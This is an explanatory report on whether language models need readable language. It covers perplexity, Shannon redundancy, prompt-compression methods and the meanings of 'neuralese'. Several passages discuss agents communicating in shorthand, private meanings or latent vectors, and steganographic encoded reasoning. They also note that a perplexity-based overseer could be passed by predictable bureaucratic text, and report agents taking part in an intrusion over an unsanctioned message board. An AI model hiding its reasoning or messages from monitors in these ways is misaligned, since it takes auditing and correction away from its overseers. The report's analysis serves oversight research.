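# Whether language models need human-readable language

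## Readable, predictable and recoverable text

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People write to these models in ordinary prose and get prose back. Engineers who connect several models usually have them write to each other in English prose too, though the models may not need it. Prose is long, which adds computing time, but it also lets people check what the models are doing.

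One message can take very different forms. Suppose one model has to warn another about maintenance on a server:

- As a sentence: "The server will be down on Tuesday from two until four in the morning, so please run the backup on Monday night."
- As shorthand: srv↓ Tue 02–04 ⇒ backup Mon夜
- As a vector, which is a list of numbers: [0.21, −1.37, 0.08, 2.94, …], perhaps thousands of entries long.

Anyone who knows English can use the sentence, and so can any capable language model. Shorthand is text shortened with abbreviations, symbols or mixed languages so that ordinary readers struggle with it. A system administrator could probably work out this example, though the Chinese character for "night" might be difficult. Most people couldn't follow twenty pages in the same style, but a strong model could still answer questions about them. People can't use the vector, and neither can most models,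 because a model can use it only if engineers have set it up to accept another model's internal numbers.

*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes a longer example of shorthand, which a model made from a Chinese court judgment. The buyer of a flat had waited years for the title certificate and sued for damages. The passage on damages ends "Cap 3y pre-suit=>52531". It gives a price of 368,636 yuan and a bank rate of 4.75% just before that, and a patient reader can confirm that three years' interest on the price at that rate comes to 52,531 yuan. Few readers could follow the passage that far without knowing that K stands for the contract.

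### Tokens, agents and the cost of length

Language models read and write tokens, units that are often a whole word and sometimes part of one. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Rare symbols and emoji can take several tokens each, so a string that looks short on the page can use many tokens.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, compares it to a journal. The model writes down some intermediate thoughts, takes them back in as input and runs again until it is fairly confident of its answer or reaches a limit on thinking time. Because the journal is in a natural language, people can check it for signs of harmful intent, and so can weaker models that people have more reason to trust. Linch calls this safety benefit accidental.

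An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools, memory and messages to other agents. It does nearly all of this through text. Notes that an agent saves take up room in its context window when it reads them later, and a message to ten other agents takes up room in ten windows. The volume of text can be large. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Baronchelli (2026) cites in *Neuralese in plain English*.

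When text is too long for a model's context window, the simplest remedy is to cut off the excess, which loses whatever it contained. Even when the text fits, Zhu and colleagues point out that models do not always use long inputs reliably. Both problems have led to interest in expressing the same content in fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues' own shorthand, BabelTele, kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the length by their headline measure.

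### Three properties of a text

Readability is how well a person can get the meaning of a text by reading it. The direct way to measure it is to give people the text and ask them questions about it. Zhu and colleagues paid university students to read passages either in the original or in BabelTele and answer multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. They also recorded how difficult the students found the task and how long it took.

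Readability formulas are easier to use than questionnaires, but they are weaker evidence that people understand a text. The Dale–Chall score, which Zhu and colleagues also computed, rises with average sentence length and with the share of words missing from a list of about 3,000 that American schoolchildren know. It ignores word order, so shuffling the words inside every sentence of a children's story would not change the score, though no child could follow the result. Chinese characters and abbreviations count as difficult words even when the reader knows them. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the score as a check on the surface of a text and rely on the questionnaires to measure comprehension.

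Predictability concerns a model, and it has an exact definition. At each point in a text a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The surprisal of the token that does come is the information it carries, in bits:

surprisal(token) = −log₂ P(token | the tokens before it)

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and every further halving of the probability adds another bit. Perplexity turns the average into a single figure for the whole text:

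perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token)

Suppose a model has read "The server will be" and gives the next three tokens, "down", "on" and "Tuesday", probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8.

Surprisals: 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits, an average of 2 bits per token.
Perplexity: 2² = 4.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Zhu and colleagues ran the same ten English passages through eight models and got average perplexities from 6.93 to 14.94. Some of that spread may come from differences in how the models split text into tokens, so researchers also divide the total surprisal by the number of characters or bytes, which is the same for every model.

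When a writer cuts every word the reader could have guessed, the text's average surprisal goes up, so high perplexity is not in itself a defect.

Machine recoverability is how well a model can use a text to answer questions or do tasks that depend on its content. The usual test has two stages. One model compresses a document without seeing the questions, so that it cannot save only the answers. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, then answers the questions from the compressed version alone. Researchers divide its accuracy by the accuracy it reaches with the original document, so a model that gets 90 questions right from the original and 81 from the shorthand has kept 90% of its performance. The score needs a baseline, because a model may get some answers right by guessing or from its training. Zhu and colleagues state that they measure behaviour, specifically success at tasks,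 and do not claim that a model "understands" shorthand as a person would.

People easily confuse readable, predictable and recoverable text, as when they assume that text they can't read is also meaningless to a language model. Ordinary examples are enough to tell the three properties apart.

| Text | Readable to people | Predictable to a model | Recoverable by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passphrase of words drawn at random from a list of 3,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
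| "Lorem ipsum", the garbled Latin that designers use as filler | No | Yes, from long exposure | No, there is nothing to recover |
| The opening moves of a chess game in standard notation | Only to players | Yes | Yes |
| A plain sentence deep inside a very long input | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| BabelTele shorthand | Poorly | No | Mostly |

The passphrase is the most extreme case. Its words are random, so no model can bring its perplexity below 3,000 per word, yet a child could read it aloud and a model could identify its third word. The chess moves show that readability depends on the reader. A specialist may immediately understand what an ordinary supervisor cannot, so a study that tests university students measures readability only for them.

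### Three forms of unreadable communication

People may be unable to follow communication between models because the text is unreadable, because its words have unfamiliar meanings, or because there is no text.

Shorthand like that of the court judgment is unreadable, but it is still text. It leaves a record in tokens, which a person can store, search, and give to another model to expand into prose. Every measurement described above applies to it. A sudden rise in perplexity would give some warning that agents had begun to write this way.

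Readable words with private meanings are harder to notice than shorthand, because a person who meets shorthand at least knows that they have not understood it. Baronchelli, who studies how groups of agents settle on names for things, describes a simulated town where "clean null" meant that a proper test of a claim had found nothing. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. Anyone can read the two words, but to know what the result means, a person would have to find out what the tool counted as a proper test. Readability formulas can't detect these private meanings, and comprehension questions can do so only if whoever sets them already knows the meaning.

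The remaining form, latent communication, passes a model's internal vectors to another model in place of text. Models already compute with vectors and convert the result into text at the end, as Scribner (2026) explains in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, so agents that pass the vectors directly skip the conversion. Without tokens, researchers cannot calculate surprisal or check vocabulary against a list. Recoverability is the only property they can still measure in the same way, by seeing whether the receiving model does its task.

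### The changing meaning of "neuralese"

Writers have used the word "neuralese" for several of these things. It first referred to vectors that artificial agents sent each other. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied pairs of agents that had learned to cooperate in simple games. In one game, two simulated cars had to cross the same intersection without colliding, though neither could see the other. At every step, each car sent the other a vector. The agents developed this code as they learned to play the game well; no person designed it. A human observer could not tell from the numbers alone whether the cars were reporting their exact coordinates throughout or only announcing when they entered and left the intersection. The researchers described the code as "an artificial language we might call 'neuralese'", and set out to translate it by matching each vector with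 the human phrase that would give a listener the same belief about the situation.

These were small networks trained for one game, and they had never learned a human language. Writers later applied the word to language models, using it for the reasoning of a single agent rather than messages between agents. *AI 2027*, a speculative scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a model with "neuralese recurrence and memory". Baronchelli writes in his short history of the term that this lets the model reason for longer without writing its thoughts down as text. Linch also uses the word this way, for a model that would feed a long stream of numbers back to itself in place of the written journal.

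A 2025 research agenda on monitoring models' reasoning kept this narrow sense of "neuralese" and called unreadable text "encoded reasoning". Baronchelli summarizes three kinds of encoded reasoning: linguistic drift, where the wording gradually leaves ordinary language; steganography, where a harmless-looking text carries a hidden message; and alien reasoning, where people cannot follow the steps. Researchers at Facebook had already seen drift in 2017, when their negotiating bots began to diverge from human language as both sides learned from each other.

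Microsoft dropped the distinction in December 2026. Its report *AI Safety Can't Wait*, according to Baronchelli, uses "neuralese" for any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them. By that definition, BabelTele and hidden chains of thought are both neuralese. Baronchelli objects that even this broad term does not usually cover plain words to which agents have given their own meanings. On the day the report came out, Scribner explained neuralese to Axios readers in something close to the original sense, as a mathematical language that agents use instead of text.

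What counts as evidence depends on how neuralese is defined. Scribner presented the report as a warning from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that agents are already talking to each other in a language of their own. If neuralese includes any text that people cannot follow, a heavily abbreviated log would be enough to make the warning true. If it means vectors, the warning is true only if systems in use exchange internal states, which is a much larger claim. Scribner adds that researchers have seen neuralese in controlled experiments, but that Smith did not specify which agents communicate this way or how widespread it is. The words Scribner quotes from Smith are about models doing more of their reasoning internally and writing less of it down, not about agents communicating with each other.

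Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its models from using neuralese, and a rule like that needs a definition engineers can check. Shorthand, private meanings and latent communication are narrower terms, each with its own test. From here on, this report uses "neuralese" only where a source does, and specifies which form the source describes.

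## What the redundancy in prose is for

Shorthand is shorter than prose mainly because it leaves out words and letters that a reader could have predicted. The predictable part of a message is its redundancy, and English has a lot of it. Some of it helps any reader, but some helps only people, who take in one word at a time and often forget or mishear.

### Shannon's guessing game

The mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured redundancy by comparing a language with random text in the same alphabet:

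redundancy = 1 − H / Hmax

H is the entropy of the language, which is the average surprisal per letter for an ideal predictor. Hmax is the entropy it would have if every symbol were equally likely. English has 27 symbols if the space counts as one, so Hmax is log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

H is much harder to find, because it depends on everything that makes English predictable, from spelling to plot. Using only patterns that span up to eight letters, Shannon had put H at about 2.3 bits and redundancy at about 50%. To include longer patterns he turned to human subjects, since anyone who speaks a language has a large implicit knowledge of its statistics. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), describes the procedure:

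1. The subject guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage.
2. If the guess is right, the experimenter confirms it. If it is wrong, the experimenter gives the correct letter.
3. The subject goes on to the next letter, with all the text so far in view.
4. The record shows a dash for every correct guess and the letter itself for every wrong one.

One passage began like this, with the record underneath:

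```
THE ROOM WAS NOT VERY LIGHT
----ROO------NOT-V-----I---
```

The subject correctly guessed 89 of the passage's 129 letters. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. Shannon pointed out that the second line contains the same information as the first, even though dashes replace most of the letters. An identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses and could fill in every dash, and two copies of one language model are close to being such twins.

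In another version the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and the record showed how many guesses each letter took. Out of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five. These counts put a ceiling on H. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, then

H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound would be zero if every letter were guessed correctly on the first try, and the full 4.75 bits if the number of guesses were spread evenly between 1 and 27.

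Shannon then varied how many preceding letters the subject could see. With none, the best guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. With 100, the subject's first guess was right 80 times in 100. Shannon calculated that H was then at most 1.3 bits per letter and at least 0.6, the smallest entropy that could produce the same pattern of guesses.

At 1.3 bits: 1 − 1.3/4.75 = 0.73
At 0.6 bits: 1 − 0.6/4.75 = 0.87

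Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit of information per letter, making it roughly 75% redundant. He acknowledged considerable sampling error and found that newspapers, scientific work and poetry were generally harder to guess.

The estimate has held up well. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played the same game with four language models. Given 100 characters of context, the models' results fell within Shannon's bounds. The results kept improving as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so text from several pages back still helps a model predict the next letter. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran 925 stories from Reddit through a large open model and got an average of 3.7 bits per token. At three or four characters per token, that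 is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

*Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008) calculates that 100 pages of English, with an entropy of 1.3 bits per letter, could in theory shrink to 27 without losing a letter. The resemblance to BabelTele's 27.9% is a coincidence, because Shannon's figure is based on letters and exact recovery of the original, while BabelTele's is based on tokens and preserving only the meaning. Much of the redundancy Shannon measured is also in spelling, such as the *u* that follows *q*, and a model's tokens already remove most of that, so his figure does not mean that three-quarters of the words on a page are superfluous.

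### What it does for people

Redundancy lets people understand messages that arrive damaged. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) gives speech errors, conversation at the next café table and lapses of attention as everyday sources of damage. Noisy-channel accounts treat comprehension as a calculation of what the speaker probably meant:

P(intended | heard) ∝ P(heard | intended) × P(intended)

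The sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle receives a daughter, but people often assume that the speaker dropped the word "to". If speakers drop such a word once in 100 sentences, and are 1,000 times as likely to mean that the daughter got the candle as the reverse, the reading with "to" restored is about ten times as probable as the literal one (1,000 × 1/100 = 10).

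*Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) found that people behave roughly this way. Participants leaned towards plausible meanings, especially when a small change to the wording would produce one. They did this more when the conversation seemed error-prone and less when absurd sentences were common. The cause is still in dispute. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025), some researchers think that people understand the odd sentence correctly and go wrong only when answering the question about it.

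Grammar often repeats what the words already make clear. In "The dog chewed the bone", readers don't need word order to tell who did the chewing. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) tested how common this is in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*. They took verbs with their subjects and objects from real sentences, removed the word order and grammatical endings, and asked English and Russian speakers which noun was doing the action. The English speakers answered correctly about 89% of the time and the Russian speakers about 87%. Grammar was therefore essential in at most 10–15% of these clauses. These include sentences like "Ray helped Lu", where either person could have helped the other, and sentences describing something the reader wouldn't expect.

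If a log contains "pump stopped, pressure rose", either event could have caused the other, and a "because" or a "so" would show which did. *The Role of UID for the Usage of Verb Phrase Ellipsis* cites evidence that speakers tend to leave out connectives, articles and case markers where they are predictable. The connectives that remain are therefore more likely to be ones the listener needed, and a compressor that deletes every "because" deletes those as well.

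Speakers may also use optional words to control the flow of information. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers prefer the version of a sentence that spreads surprisal more evenly when grammar allows a choice. Levy and Jaeger, in *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*, examined 3,452 relative clauses from recorded American speech, such as "How big is the family (that) you cook for?" Without "that", the word "you" both signals a new clause and begins its content. Speakers included "that" more often when the first word of the clause would otherwise have been hard to predict.

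Levy and Jaeger gave two reasons why an even flow of information might be best. It would let people talk close to the fastest rate a noisy channel can carry without exceeding it. It would also save effort if difficulty rises faster than surprisal. Suppose that difficulty grows with the square of surprisal and that two words carry 8 bits between them. If each word carries 4 bits, the total difficulty is 16 + 16 = 32 units. If one carries 1 bit and the other carries 7, the total is 1 + 49 = 50. If difficulty rises only in proportion to surprisal, the total is 8 either way, so an even split saves no effort.

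The best evidence on reading comes from *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 2.2 million measurements of how long people spent on each word of English texts and found that reading time rose linearly with surprisal. Juzek (2024), in *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices*, used 936 pairs of sentences covering nine grammatical choices to test the hypothesis that people spread information evenly, and found that it predicted little about which version people had used. Evenness is therefore a weaker explanation of redundancy than error correction, although needless words can still speed up a listener. *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* (2026) reviews research in which people asked to find "the blue square" found it sooner than people asked to find "the square", even if there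 was only one square.

Speech also has to stay at a speed people can manage. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. A syllable carried 4.8 bits in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, but languages with less information per syllable were spoken faster, and the average was about 39 bits per second. At that rate a Basque speaker would need about eight syllables a second and a Vietnamese speaker about five. These bit counts take account only of neighbouring syllables within a word, so they are not comparable with Shannon's. The researchers measured how fast people talk, but only inferred that listeners' limits help to set the pace.

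Memory is another limit. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that minimize the information shared between what came before and what comes next. These codes broke messages into separate parts that resemble words and phrases. This shared information is also low in real languages.

### One wrong character

Redundancy also lets a reader notice that something has gone wrong. Here is a safety instruction in prose and in shorthand, first as the writer intended it and then with one character changed:

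- Prose: "Do not open the valve while the pressure is above 50 bar. Wait until the gauge has fallen below 50, because escaping steam can burn you."
- Damaged prose: "Do not open the valve while the pressure is abose 50 bar. Wait until …"
- Shorthand: P>50bar ⇒ valve shut
- Damaged shorthand: P<50bar ⇒ valve shut

Most people would notice the misprint in the prose and read it as "above". "Abode" and "abuse" are also one letter away from the misprint, but neither makes sense there. An accident would have to change all five letters to turn "above" into "below".

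Damage to a single character of the shorthand can reverse the rule. The result is still well formed, but an operator following it would keep the valve shut when the pressure is low and might conclude that opening it is fine when the pressure is high. Someone who knows about steam might suspect an error. But if the damage had changed 50 to 80 instead, even an engineer might have no reason to doubt the rule.

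Prose protects numbers less than it protects words. Grammar helps a reader predict a word but not a pressure limit, so the reader can catch an error in the limit only if the writer has repeated or explained it. If the first 50 in the prose became 80, the reader would see two different limits and know that something was wrong, though not which figure to trust. Without the second sentence, the reader could not notice the error, just as in the shorthand.

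The prose is also 136 characters long, and the shorthand is 20. If accidents affected every character at the same rate, the prose would have nearly seven times as many, most of them harmless. Engineers can catch such accidents with fewer extra characters by using a checksum, a short number that a computer calculates from a message before sending it and again on arrival. Adding a checksum of a few characters to the end of the shorthand would almost certainly reveal any of these changes, because the two numbers would not match.

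### When the reader is a model

If the reader is a language model, the whole message fits in its context window, and every character arrives as sent, then the message doesn't need redundancy to repair damage in transit. Computer networks already come close to delivering every character as sent, because they use checksums to detect damaged data and send it again.

Language models also don't need redundancy to give them a comfortable reading pace. A standard model does roughly the same amount of computing for every token it reads, surprising or not, and it doesn't have to keep up with a speaker. Writing is different, because a model that reasons in fewer tokens also gets fewer steps of computing. In *The Density of Thought*, Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) told a small model to work in compact symbolic notation, and its score on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 36 to 30,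 though this was a small test of one model. Even when writing, models do not seem to need an even flow of information in general. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, found that uneven swings in density were characteristic of models' correct solutions to hard mathematics problems.

A model also doesn't need much help with memory. It can draw on any earlier token in the context window, so a name that appears once at the top of a message is still available at the bottom. Models sometimes miss things in long inputs, and a reminder might help, but it also makes the input longer. The problem is more serious for agents, because the earlier text may no longer be in the window. An agent may save a terse note and read it weeks later without the conversation that made it clear.

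Disambiguation is harder to give up, because an ambiguous message stays ambiguous even when it is transmitted without errors. A model can usually guess the likely meaning, as Mahowald and colleagues' participants did, and it might still score well on average on compressed text that had lost all its word order. But its errors would be concentrated in the clauses that describe something unexpected, which may be the ones that matter most in a safety report. Other notations can prevent ambiguity as well as prose can. An arrow from Ray to Lu shows who helped whom in a single character, and mathematical notation is often both shorter and less ambiguous than English.

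A checksum can't detect the writer's own mistakes. If the model that compressed the valve instruction wrote "<" by accident, the checksum would match and the receiving model would get an exact copy of the wrong rule. Compressing a message can introduce such mistakes. A reader, whether a model or a person, can catch them only if the message contains something else to check against, such as a second statement of the limit or the reason for it. A compact message can still repeat its critical figures without going back to full sentences.

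Auditing doesn't depend on the receiving model. A person who checks the messages afterwards still has human memory and reading speed, and may know nothing about the task. The receiving model can follow the valve rule without the clause about steam, but an auditor can use that clause to judge whether the rule makes sense. Shorthand also saves an auditor less time than its length suggests. Shain and colleagues' results imply that people already read predictable words quickly, so removing them leaves the words that take longest to read.

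### Predictable text that is hard to read

Extra redundancy does not always make a text easier for people to understand. Official letters are full of stock phrases that a model predicts easily and many citizens cannot follow. In *Glitter*, Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026) present a tool that colours each word of a text according to its surprisal for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They ran it on an administrative decision, a kind of text they regard as inherently difficult. The tool marked formulas such as "submit all required documentation within the prescribed time limits" as highly predictable, although an official could have put them more plainly.

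Černý and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-2 learned from a large amount of legal and bureaucratic writing, so it guesses such phrases better than the people who receive the letters do. They suggest that long runs of very predictable words could even be a warning sign of technical legal language. *Glitter* is a demonstration with a limited manual check of administrative texts and no tests on readers, but research on reading times is consistent with their explanation. Shain and colleagues found that surprisal from the smallest version of GPT-2 matched people's reading times better than surprisal from GPT-3, which has more than 1,000 times as many parameters and predicts text better. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes a broader trend in which surprisal captures less of what slows people down as models grow more powerful.

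How redundant a text is depends on who is predicting it. Zhong and colleagues found that children's stories are highly predictable to a model. The stories are also easy to read because their words and events are familiar to children. An official letter can be predictable to a model because its training covers background that the recipient often lacks. An overseer who flagged only messages with high perplexity would therefore pass one written entirely in bureaucratic formulas, even if few people could understand it.

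## How a model recovers meaning from text people cannot read

A message needs to carry only what its reader cannot infer. "The usual place at eight" is enough for an old friend, but a stranger would need an address. Information theory puts a number on this. If a reader who knows the context would give message x the probability p, the ideal code for x has this many bits:

code length(x) = −log₂ p(x | context)

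The formula is the same as for surprisal, but here the context includes everything the reader knows as well as the text so far.

Suppose one of 16 servers has failed, and an engineer has to tell Ana and Ben which one. Ana knows nothing about the servers, so she gives each a probability of 1/16. Ben has heard that server 7 is overheating, so he gives it a probability of 1/2 and each of the other fifteen 1/30.

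| Server that failed | Bits needed to tell Ana | Bits needed to tell Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Server 7 | log₂ 16 = 4 | log₂ 2 = 1 |
| Any other server | log₂ 16 = 4 | log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 |

Ben's knowledge makes expected news shorter and unexpected news longer. The engineer also has to know what Ben knows. A one-bit message meaning "the one you'd expect" would be no use to Ana.

### Prediction as compression

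A language model's probabilities can serve as the p in this formula. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding uses them to turn text into bits, with the string AIXI as an example. The program starts with all the numbers from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a share in proportion to its probability. A gets the numbers from 0 to 0.45. The program then divides A's share among the possible second letters, and I gets 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter shrinks the share, though likely letters shrink it less. The program then sends a short binary number that identifies the final share, which takes seven bits for AIXI. A receiver with an identical model repeats the divisions and reads off the letters.

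Training a language model minimizes the average length of such codes, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to shrink a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for the common compression program gzip. The 8.9% excludes the model, which the receiver must already have. With the model included, the total was 14 times the size of the original text. Random data did not shrink at all, since no knowledge helps to predict it.

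This equivalence doesn't show that a model can read compressed text. A chatbot given the seven bits for AIXI in its prompt couldn't use them, because a separate program does the decoding. Shorthand has to work without that program, so the model must read it like any other text and work out what is missing.

### Deleting what a model can predict

A simple way to apply the principle to prose is to delete the predictable parts and leave the reader to fill them in. Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, do this with a method called Selective Context:

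1. A small language model calculates the surprisal of every token, one sentence at a time.
2. A program groups the tokens into phrases and adds up the surprisals in each phrase.
3. The program ranks the phrases and deletes those below a cut-off, such as the lower half.

They show the effect on a paper about continual learning (CL), in which a model learns one task after another. The error "be deal" is in the original.

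- Before: "Ideal CL models in the real world should be deal with domain shifts"
- After: "Ideal CL models in should deal domain shifts"

Models still recovered the gist when the program deleted half the content. Their answers scored 0.900 for similarity to the answers they gave from the full text, where 1 is a perfect match. But random deletion scored 0.873, so this measure gives high scores even to careless compression.

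*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) refined the method for prompts that contain an instruction, several worked examples and a question. The program keeps most of the instruction and the question, and first discards whole examples. It then goes through the remaining text in segments of 100 tokens, calculating surprisal from the compressed version of the earlier segments. This matters for repeated words, because a name is easy to predict after its first appearance only if that appearance is still in the text. Without this segment-by-segment step, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 79.1% to 72.9%.

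One of the worked examples is about Sam, who buys boxes of highlighter pens and resells them. These are four lines of its solution:

| Original | Compressed |
|---|---|
| `He bought 12 * 30 = 360 highlighters in total.` | `He 2 3ters in` |
| `After selling these 5 boxes there were 360 - 30 = 330 highlighters remaining.` | `Afterelling these boxes there 36030lters` |
| `In total, then, he earned $220 + $15 = $235.` | `In total, he015` |
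| `The answer is 115` | `The answer is 115` |

At the strongest setting, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, solved 77.3% of new problems with a 117-token prompt and 78.9% with the original 2,366-token prompt. But it could solve a problem about somebody else without Sam's figures. It solved 48.8% with no examples, so it may have needed only a reminder of what a step-by-step solution looks like. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model could recover what the compressor had deleted.

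### What deletion loses

An ideal code still uses one bit for a word with a probability of 1/2. Deletion uses none, so the reader has to guess the word. Another prompt that Jiang and colleagues compressed contains a logic puzzle in which each person says that somebody else either lies or tells the truth. One line of the compressed version reads "Vina says Jerry". The missing words were easy to predict in that there were only two possibilities, but the solution depends on which one was deleted.

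The reader may not notice that text is missing. Shannon's guessing game left a dash for every missing letter, but Selective Context and LLMLingua don't mark what they remove. If a compressor removes "was" and "by" from "Lu was paid by Ray", the result is "Lu paid Ray", a complete sentence that reverses who paid whom.

Selective Context is especially prone to deleting negations, because it scores a phrase by adding up its tokens' surprisals. A phrase of three tokens with 3 bits each scores 9, while the single word "not" with 4 bits scores 4. The program would therefore delete "not" first, even though it is more surprising than any token in the phrase.

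A compressor usually keeps numbers because they are hard to predict, but tokenizers split long numbers into pieces, and the compressor may drop some of them. Jiang and colleagues include a conversation about formatting a table of beam energies for a Linac, a machine used in radiotherapy. One entry is 0.100E-03, which means 0.0001. Compression removed the minus sign, making the figure a million times larger. The model listed 32 energy levels when given the full prompt and 12 when given the compressed one.

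A model can sometimes detect that compressed text is missing information. Li and colleagues put 200 questions to GPT-3.5 at each level of compression. It declined to answer 4 of them when half the content was removed and 27 when 80% was removed. The share of its statements that the full-text answers did not support also rose, from 3.8% to 8.6%. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by altered meaning from errors caused by lost information, and identifies lost information as a primary trigger.

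Some newer compressors don't rely on surprisal. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer et al., 2026) describes LLMLingua-2, which uses a small model trained to classify tokens for compression. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for short and medium-length prompts that needs no training and always gives the same output for the same input. A designer who uses explicit rules can forbid the program to delete negations, numbers and names.

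### Scrambled words and noisy strings

Scrambling the letters within words makes text hard for people to read, but it destroys much less information than deletion because it keeps every letter. Five different letters have 120 possible orders, so their order carries at most log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. If only one of those orders is an English word, a reader who knows that word can recover it without any of those bits.

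In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could use this knowledge. They took sentences from news quizzes that were too recent for the models to have memorized and shuffled the letters of every word, leaving numerals alone. One sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", for "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". When asked to restore the sentences, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, removed about 95% of the single-character differences between the scrambled sentences and the originals. Other models did much worse. On a set of mathematical word problems, scrambling the questions lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

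Scrambling loses information when two words differ only in the order of their inner letters, as "form" and "from" do. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) counted such cases in a large collection of British texts and found that they were relatively rare and that context often made the meaning clear. Small models trained on text with scrambled inner letters did nearly as well as models trained on clean text, though shuffling whole words hurt performance somewhat.

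The strings in Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, look much stranger. To make one, a program shuffles the words of a sentence and inserts exclamation marks. It then tries replacing one token at a time, keeping the replacement that makes two small open models most likely to translate the string back into the original. A sentence about the stock price of GoldMine Inc. rising by 20% in a week turned into a string that includes this:

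`priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc. weekestig %}20% durch`

Duan and colleagues gave such strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in ordinary English. Some passages described things that another model had invented, so that the answers could not come from training. Others were simple mathematics problems. The average scores were:

| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Simple mathematics |
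|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Unnatural string | 80% | 54% |

The models clearly got information from the strings. But the shuffled words alone were enough to answer about half the questions on invented facts, which suggests that many of those questions needed only a keyword. The strings lost much more on the mathematics problems, which also require knowing which number belongs to what. The GoldMine string keeps the 20% but omits the word "increased", so a model could easily give the size of the change and still have to guess its direction.

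### What happens inside the model

No one has established how models recover meaning from text people cannot read. Cao and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's ability might come from its size or from errors in its training text, but they had no access to the model's internals.

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the internal vectors that open Llama models computed for long English words with those for scrambled versions that kept the first and last letters in place. When they scrambled a quarter of the inner letters, the two vectors nearly matched by the final layer. When they scrambled all of them, the similarity reached only about 0.5 out of 1. Hiding the rest of the sentence made almost no difference. They also found that some attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens, consistently focused on the pieces of the scrambled word.

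Context mattered more for Duan and colleagues' strings. When they removed tokens one at a time, words from the original passage generally affected the model's internal state more than the noise did. Adding the question brought that state closer to the one the original passage produced. The two findings are compatible because the letters of a long word usually fit only that word, while a jumbled list of words may fit several sentences. Both studies show which parts of the input matter and when the internal vectors change, but neither fully explains how the model arrives at its answer. Zhu and colleagues leave the same question open for BabelTele.

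### Why shorthand borrows from human writing

A tokenizer's vocabulary consists largely of strings that are common in human text, so an ordinary word often takes one token while its scrambled version takes several. Rare symbols can also take several tokens each. If a symbol is missing from the vocabulary, many tokenizers spell it out in bytes, the units in which computers store text. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, and most emoji take at least four.

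Models can cope with text split into unusual tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) changed only how the text was split. Chat models kept up to 93.4% of their performance with random splits and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. The models still have to process all of these tokens, and splitting "maintenance" into characters produces 11. This tolerance also varies between languages, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

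A message that uses an invented symbol also has to define it. Models can use "⇒" without a definition because people have written it in many proofs and notes. If the definition of a new symbol takes 12 tokens and each use saves 2, the symbol shortens the message only if it appears at least seven times.

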